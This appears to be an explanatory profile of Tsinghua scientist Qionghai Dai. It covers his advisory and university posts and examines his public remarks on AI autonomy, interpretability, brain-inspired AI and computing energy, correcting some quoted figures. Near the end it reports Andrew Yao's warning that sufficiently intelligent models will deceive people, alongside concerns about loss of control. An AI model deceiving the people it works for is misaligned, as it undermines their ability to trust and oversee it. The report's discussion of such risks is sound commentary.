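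The premier appoints the counsellors, who belong to a Counsellors' Office directly under the State Council. The system is part of the Party's "united front", its effort to keep the support of influential people outside the Party. The head of the Party's United Front Work Department attended the ceremony. Peking University's newsletter *北大文科工作简报* (2020) notes that one of the new counsellors belonged to a minor party, the China Democratic League, and that another, an economist, belonged to no party.

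National regulations from 2009 govern the counsellor system, and provinces have their own versions. Under Inner Mongolia's *内蒙古自治区人民政府参事工作暂行办法* (2019), which is based on the national text, counsellors come mainly from the minor parties and people of no party, but experts who are Communist Party members are also eligible. Counsellors there must be first appointed between the ages of 55 and 65 and may not serve past 70. If the State Council applies the same limits, Dai, appointed at 55, was at or near the minimum age.

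Counsellors investigate questions, report their findings and propose solutions. Beijing's municipal government lists similar duties for its own counsellors, who study how policies are working, comment on draft local regulations and send it suggestions. At the 2020 ceremony, Li Keqiang asked for practical proposals on the economy during the pandemic, and on jobs, healthcare, elderly care and day care. The official account doesn't mention AI, so calling Dai the government's appointed AI adviser would be wrong.

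Some of this advice reaches senior leaders. In China Daily's *Premier calls for insightful and targeted suggestions from top advisers* (2016), the counsellor Wang Huiyao said he had sent the State Council suggestions on attracting talent from overseas and heard back from Liu Yandong, then a vice-premier. Wang had also argued that China should join the International Organization for Migration, which it did in 2016, though this doesn't show that his advice changed the decision.

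The Counsellors' Office has some administrative work of its own. According to the State Council's *External mechanism to evaluate achievements in soliciting opinions* (2022), the office took charge in 2022 of a group of 24 government departments and other bodies that evaluates the results of opinion-gathering and reports back to those concerned. This role gives individual counsellors no extra authority.

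Counsellors' reports generally go to officials, not the public. None by Dai appears to have been published, so there is no way to tell what Dai advised or whether any of it concerned AI.

It is also uncertain whether Dai, who was appointed a counsellor in 2020, still serves. Gansu Province's notice of new appointments (2024) gives its counsellors five-year terms. If the State Council does the same, Dai's first term ended in mid-2025 unless it was renewed. Dai was then 60, which was not too old for renewal. Press reports from September and December 2026 give Dai's other titles but not this one, which is weak evidence that the appointment has ended.

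### Posts at Tsinghua

Dai probably has more day-to-day authority at Tsinghua than in either national role. Dai was dean of the School of Information Science and Technology by July 2020 and still held the post on 5 December 2026. The school contains several departments, including Automation, Electronic Engineering, and Computer Science and Technology. Each department has its own head and handles much of its own hiring and teaching. A dean's influence comes more from coordinating the departments and representing them to the university's leadership.

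The organisation Dai heads as dean includes the departments of Wu Jiamin and Fang Lu, Dai's main partners on the microscopes and chips. This makes it easier to build projects across departments, but Dai's position as their dean also matters when judging how credit is shared. Tsinghua opened a separate College of AI in 2024 under the computer scientist Andrew Yao, so the deanship doesn't put Dai in charge of all AI at the university.

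Dai's second management post is director of the Beijing National Research Center for Information Science and Technology, one of six national research centres that the science ministry approved in 2017. It is based at Tsinghua and brings together researchers from the university's information departments. A director can steer a centre's priorities and assemble teams for large projects, within limits set by its funders and the university. Sun's *2026第十五届中国智能产业高峰论坛举行* (People's Daily Online, 7 September 2026) still lists Dai as director, along with the CAAI presidency and the deanship. The December report from Chengdu mentions only the presidency and the deanship, but conference reports often shorten a speaker's titles, so the omission is no real sign that Dai has left the centre.

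*Qionghai Dai*, a speaker biography from the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology for a 2026 conference, also lists Dai as director of Tsinghua's Institute of Brain and Cognitive Sciences. The start date is unclear. Of Dai's posts, this one fits the research best, since Dai's group builds instruments for observing brain cell activity.

Tsinghua also lists Dai as a chief scientist of its Institute for AI International Governance, which studies how countries might manage AI together. It gives no duties for the post, which sounds closer to AI policy than any of Dai's others. Dai's Tsinghua profile doesn't include AI among the research interests, and its selected publications stop at 2014. The post looks honorary, and the listing is not evidence that Dai works on international AI governance.

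## What has Dai said in public about AI and its risks?

Dai's fullest reported speech on AI is a keynote given in Beijing on 6 July 2025 to the annual meeting of the China Association for Science and Technology. According to China Daily, Dai dismissed concerns that AI would take over human tasks, saying that current language models could not make decisions on their own and relied heavily on human input. Dai also said that deep learning is hard to explain, and that better microscopes could open a new direction for AI through neuroscience. The newspaper paraphrased most of this in English, so Dai's exact wording is uncertain.

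Press reports of three other speeches add to the picture, though two of them give Dai only a few sentences.

| Date | Occasion | Audience | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2023 | World AI Conference, Shanghai | A forum on the opportunities and risks of general-purpose AI | Computing power is AI's biggest bottleneck |
| 6 July 2025 | China Association for Science and Technology, Beijing | Scientists and engineers | AI depends on human input; neuroscience can improve it |
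| September 2026 | China Intelligent Industry Summit, Shenzhen | Officials, companies, researchers and users | Technology must solve real problems |
| 5 December 2026 | China Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Chengdu | Academics and industry, including heads of university AI schools | Basic research and talent decide the competition |

### Will AI replace human tasks?

Dai's reassurance in 2025 had a gap even at the time. Weak autonomy limits how much a machine can do unsupervised, but software can still take over a task if someone tells it what to do. Machine translation, for example, took work from translators well before language models could plan.

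The factual premise that language models can't make decisions on their own is also out of date. It was already doubtful in mid-2025, when several companies were selling coding agents. China Newsweek's *知名院士，发出警醒* (2026) reports that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, described AI in a 2026 survey of trends as turning into "AI scientists". These are agents that can propose hypotheses, design experiments, analyse the data and draw conclusions by themselves. Such an agent has to make decisions, such as which experiment to run first, or whether an odd result is a discovery or a bug.

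Dai's point about human input is better supported. The magazine expected people to ask the questions and judge the answers even with AI scientists at work, though that is a much smaller role than Dai described. The research trend the academy described doesn't show how many jobs AI has replaced in research or anywhere else.

Andrew Yao, a computer scientist also at Tsinghua, described the relationship between people and AI differently from Dai at the World AI Conference in July 2026. He said the key question was how people could form better teams with AI tools, China Newsweek reported. He added that even Tsinghua and MIT would stay at the forefront only if their staff and students adapted quickly.

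The sources consulted contain no later statement in which Dai revised or defended the 2025 view. The closest is the Shenzhen speech, in which Dai said that each technological leap, from large models to agents to embodied AI (robots and vehicles that act in the physical world), was redefining the relationship between people and machines. This is slightly at odds with the idea of models that wait for instructions, but Sun's report of the speech includes no comment from Dai about jobs or replacement.

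### Why deep learning is hard to explain

Dai gave two reasons why people struggle to explain the inner workings of deep learning models: the models are complex, and they are non-linear. The second reason is the less obvious one. In a purely linear model, each input makes its own separate contribution to the answer. A non-linear step breaks that separation. Take a tiny network with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and the rule

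y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Switching x₁ from 0 to 1 changes nothing if x₂ is 0, but raises the output from 0 to 1 if x₂ is 1. How much x₁ matters therefore depends on x₂. A language model has many layers of such steps, so a list of its weights explains very little about why it gave a particular reply.

This view is standard and sound, though it is in some tension with the reassurance about autonomy. If nobody can fully explain how a model works, any confidence about what it can't do has to come from observing it, and those observations go out of date with each new model.

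Zhang Bo, another Tsinghua computer scientist, drew a much darker conclusion from similar premises in a 2022 speech. He said that people had expected to lose control of machines only when machine intelligence neared or passed our own, but had already lost it while the machines were still rudimentary. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, published in the newsletter logogram, notes that Zhang is also chief scientist of a company selling AI security products, which gives him some incentive to stress the danger. In China Daily's account, Dai presents the difficulty as a technical fact and then turns to sensors.

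### Robots, vision and the brain

Dai described AI as a process that starts with perceiving the environment and then uses algorithms to act. Sensors matter because they turn the physical world into data. Dai said that robots and self-driving cars rely on cameras and on lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The emphasis on sensing is natural for someone who has spent a career building cameras, and it fits robots much better than chatbots, whose input is already text.

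To show the limits of current machines, Dai played a video of a humanoid robot that could somersault and climb mountains but failed to put objects on a table when something was in the way. A robot can rehearse a somersault thousands of times in simulation, but to get around an unexpected obstacle it has to detect the obstacle, work out what it blocks and choose another route. The contrast was fair in mid-2025, but a video from then is a poor guide to what robots can do now.

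Dai's explanation for the failure is more debatable. He said computer vision can locate and identify things but can't match human understanding because it was inspired by the cat's visual system, not the human one. He is broadly right about the history. From the late 1950s, the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's brain that respond to edges at particular angles, and their work inspired the layered networks that later dominated computer vision. But the choice of animal probably explains little. Hubel and Wiesel found similar cells in monkeys, the early stages of vision are much alike across mammals, and many newer vision systems use the transformer, a design that came from language processing.

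The cat does help Dai's larger argument, which is that neuroscience can improve AI. It goes roughly like this:

1. Better microscopes let researchers watch many more brain cells at once.
2. The recordings reveal how circuits in the brain process information.
3. Researchers turn those circuits into digital models.
4. The models suggest new algorithms for AI.

Dai has made real progress on the first step with his own instruments, but the other steps are harder. His microscopes show when cells are active, but finding out how they are wired together takes other methods. Even with a complete map, researchers might not know which details matter for intelligence and which only keep the cells alive.

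Dai had made much the same case in Shanghai in 2023, when he predicted that intelligence inspired by biology would lead to basic breakthroughs in algorithms. The Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao's *算法创新算力突围孕育AI新范式* (2023) mentioned this prediction alongside an American programme, begun in 2016 at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, to map every circuit in a cubic millimetre of rodent brain. The programme aimed to record 100,000 neurons and use the results to build new AI models. The language models that have changed the field since then came mostly from the transformer and far more computing power. This suggests that AI can advance a long way without copying the brain, though Dai may still be right, since decades passed between the cat experiments and useful computer vision.

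The newspaper also reported that Dai believed AI centred on "cognitive intelligence" would get started in about ten years, or around 2033. In Chinese discussions of AI, that phrase usually means understanding and reasoning, as opposed to recognising images or speech. If the test is reasoning, language models have met it well before 2033, but the forecast could still prove right if Dai meant machines built on a working theory of the brain.

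Dai's reported remarks on brain-inspired AI treat it only as an opportunity. Huang Tiejun of Peking University has also considered where it might lead. In 2015, he argued that nothing fundamental stopped engineers from approximating the human brain and then surpassing it. He was hopeful about the result but, according to logogram, acknowledged that it remained to be seen whether people would meet "angels or devils".

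### Computing power and energy

Dai spoke more admiringly of language models in the 2023 talk than in the Beijing keynote. He said that knowledge and abilities had "emerged" in them, meaning that large models could do things smaller ones could not. He also said that they could understand and generate content and help to solve scientific problems, and that their step-by-step reasoning combined data with logical knowledge.

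Dai was worried about the supply of computing power, which over the previous five years had gone from supporting AI to holding it back. According to Wenhui Bao, processors double in power every 18 months, while the demand from training AI doubles every three to four months. At those rates, processors would become four times as powerful in three years, while demand would grow at least 512-fold. Developers can fill much of that gap by buying more chips, but this also increases their spending on hardware and electricity.

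The newspaper printed a forecast, not attributed to Dai, that AI computing would use 500 billion kilowatt-hours a year by 2030, or 5% of the world's electricity. The world generates about 30 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, so 500 billion is under 2%, not 5%.

Dai proposed computing with light as a remedy, saying it could be thousands of times faster and a million times more energy-efficient. He gave the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, and said light-based chips would cut its total computing energy from that of a tonne of coal to that of a gram.

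That is hard to believe if it refers to the whole system. A gram of coal yields about three watt-hours of electricity, which would supply less than one watt over a four-hour game. AlphaGo's strongest early version ran on more than a thousand processors, and much of their work was searching through possible sequences of moves, which needs memory and branching logic that optical hardware handles badly. Even if only 1% of the energy went on work that had to stay electronic, the total saving could not exceed a hundredfold. The million-fold figure resembles the one Dai's group later measured for its ACCEL chip on a small image-sorting task, and it makes sense only for a task of that kind.

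### Industry, research and talent

In the Beijing keynote, Dai called AI a crucial strategic technology and said it was moving from "horizontal" to "vertical" development, by which he probably meant a shift from general-purpose systems towards deeper use in particular industries. He linked this shift to China's competitive edge.

Dai took up the same theme in the Shenzhen speech in September 2026, saying that AI was moving from technical breakthroughs into industry, and from the digital world into the physical one. Dai said a technology's vitality depends on whether it can "solve real problems and create real value", as well as on its breakthroughs, and gave examples from manufacturing, medicine, education, transport and energy. This fits closely with the government's "AI Plus" policy of spreading AI through the economy, which an industry ministry official also promoted at the event. Practical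 value is a reasonable standard, though a demanding one for Dai's own optical chips, whose published results still come from laboratory tests.

Three months later in Chengdu, Dai called basic research and talent the core of competition in AI, according to ITBear's *2026中国人工智能大会成都开幕* (2026), a short item on a technology news site. He said that countries with deeper original breakthroughs and better cross-disciplinary training would have more initiative in the next round of change. The two speeches are compatible, and their audiences explain much of the difference in emphasis. Shenzhen was an industry summit, while the Chengdu meeting was also the annual gathering of the people who run China's university AI schools.

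Dai's reported remarks on education are general and include no proposal on what students should learn or how universities should assess work done with AI. 新闻晨报 had listed Dai first among the conference's keynote speakers, but no account of the keynote's content was found.

### Ethics, law and extreme risks

The sources consulted contain no statement by Dai on AI ethics, AI law, international cooperation on AI, loss of control or human extinction, and no signed article or policy proposal by him on AI governance. On jobs, they contain only his brief reassurance of July 2025. Although the title of the 2023 forum mentioned risks, the problem Dai is reported to have raised there was the shortage of computing power.

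This does not show what Dai's position is. Newspapers cut long speeches down to a few lines, and Dai's advice to the State Council, which may have covered AI, is not public. As logogram points out, prominent Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines in public and sometimes repeat messages they have been told to promote, but they have considerable room to speak where the leadership has not settled on a view.

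A Chinese scientist can raise the risks of AI without breaking with the official line. In a speech in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" of AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the speech in a collection of Chinese statements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against building superhuman AI, chose the quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they are not a balanced sample of Chinese opinion.

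Yao has raised it repeatedly. In June 2025, about two weeks before Dai's Beijing keynote, Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to "existential risks", according to MIRI. Yao co-founded a series of international dialogues on AI safety in 2023. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) records that Yao signed the latest joint statement. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), from the university's Institute for AI Industry Research, summarises the statement as warning that groups with limited technical skill could gain some state-level cyberattack methods within a year.
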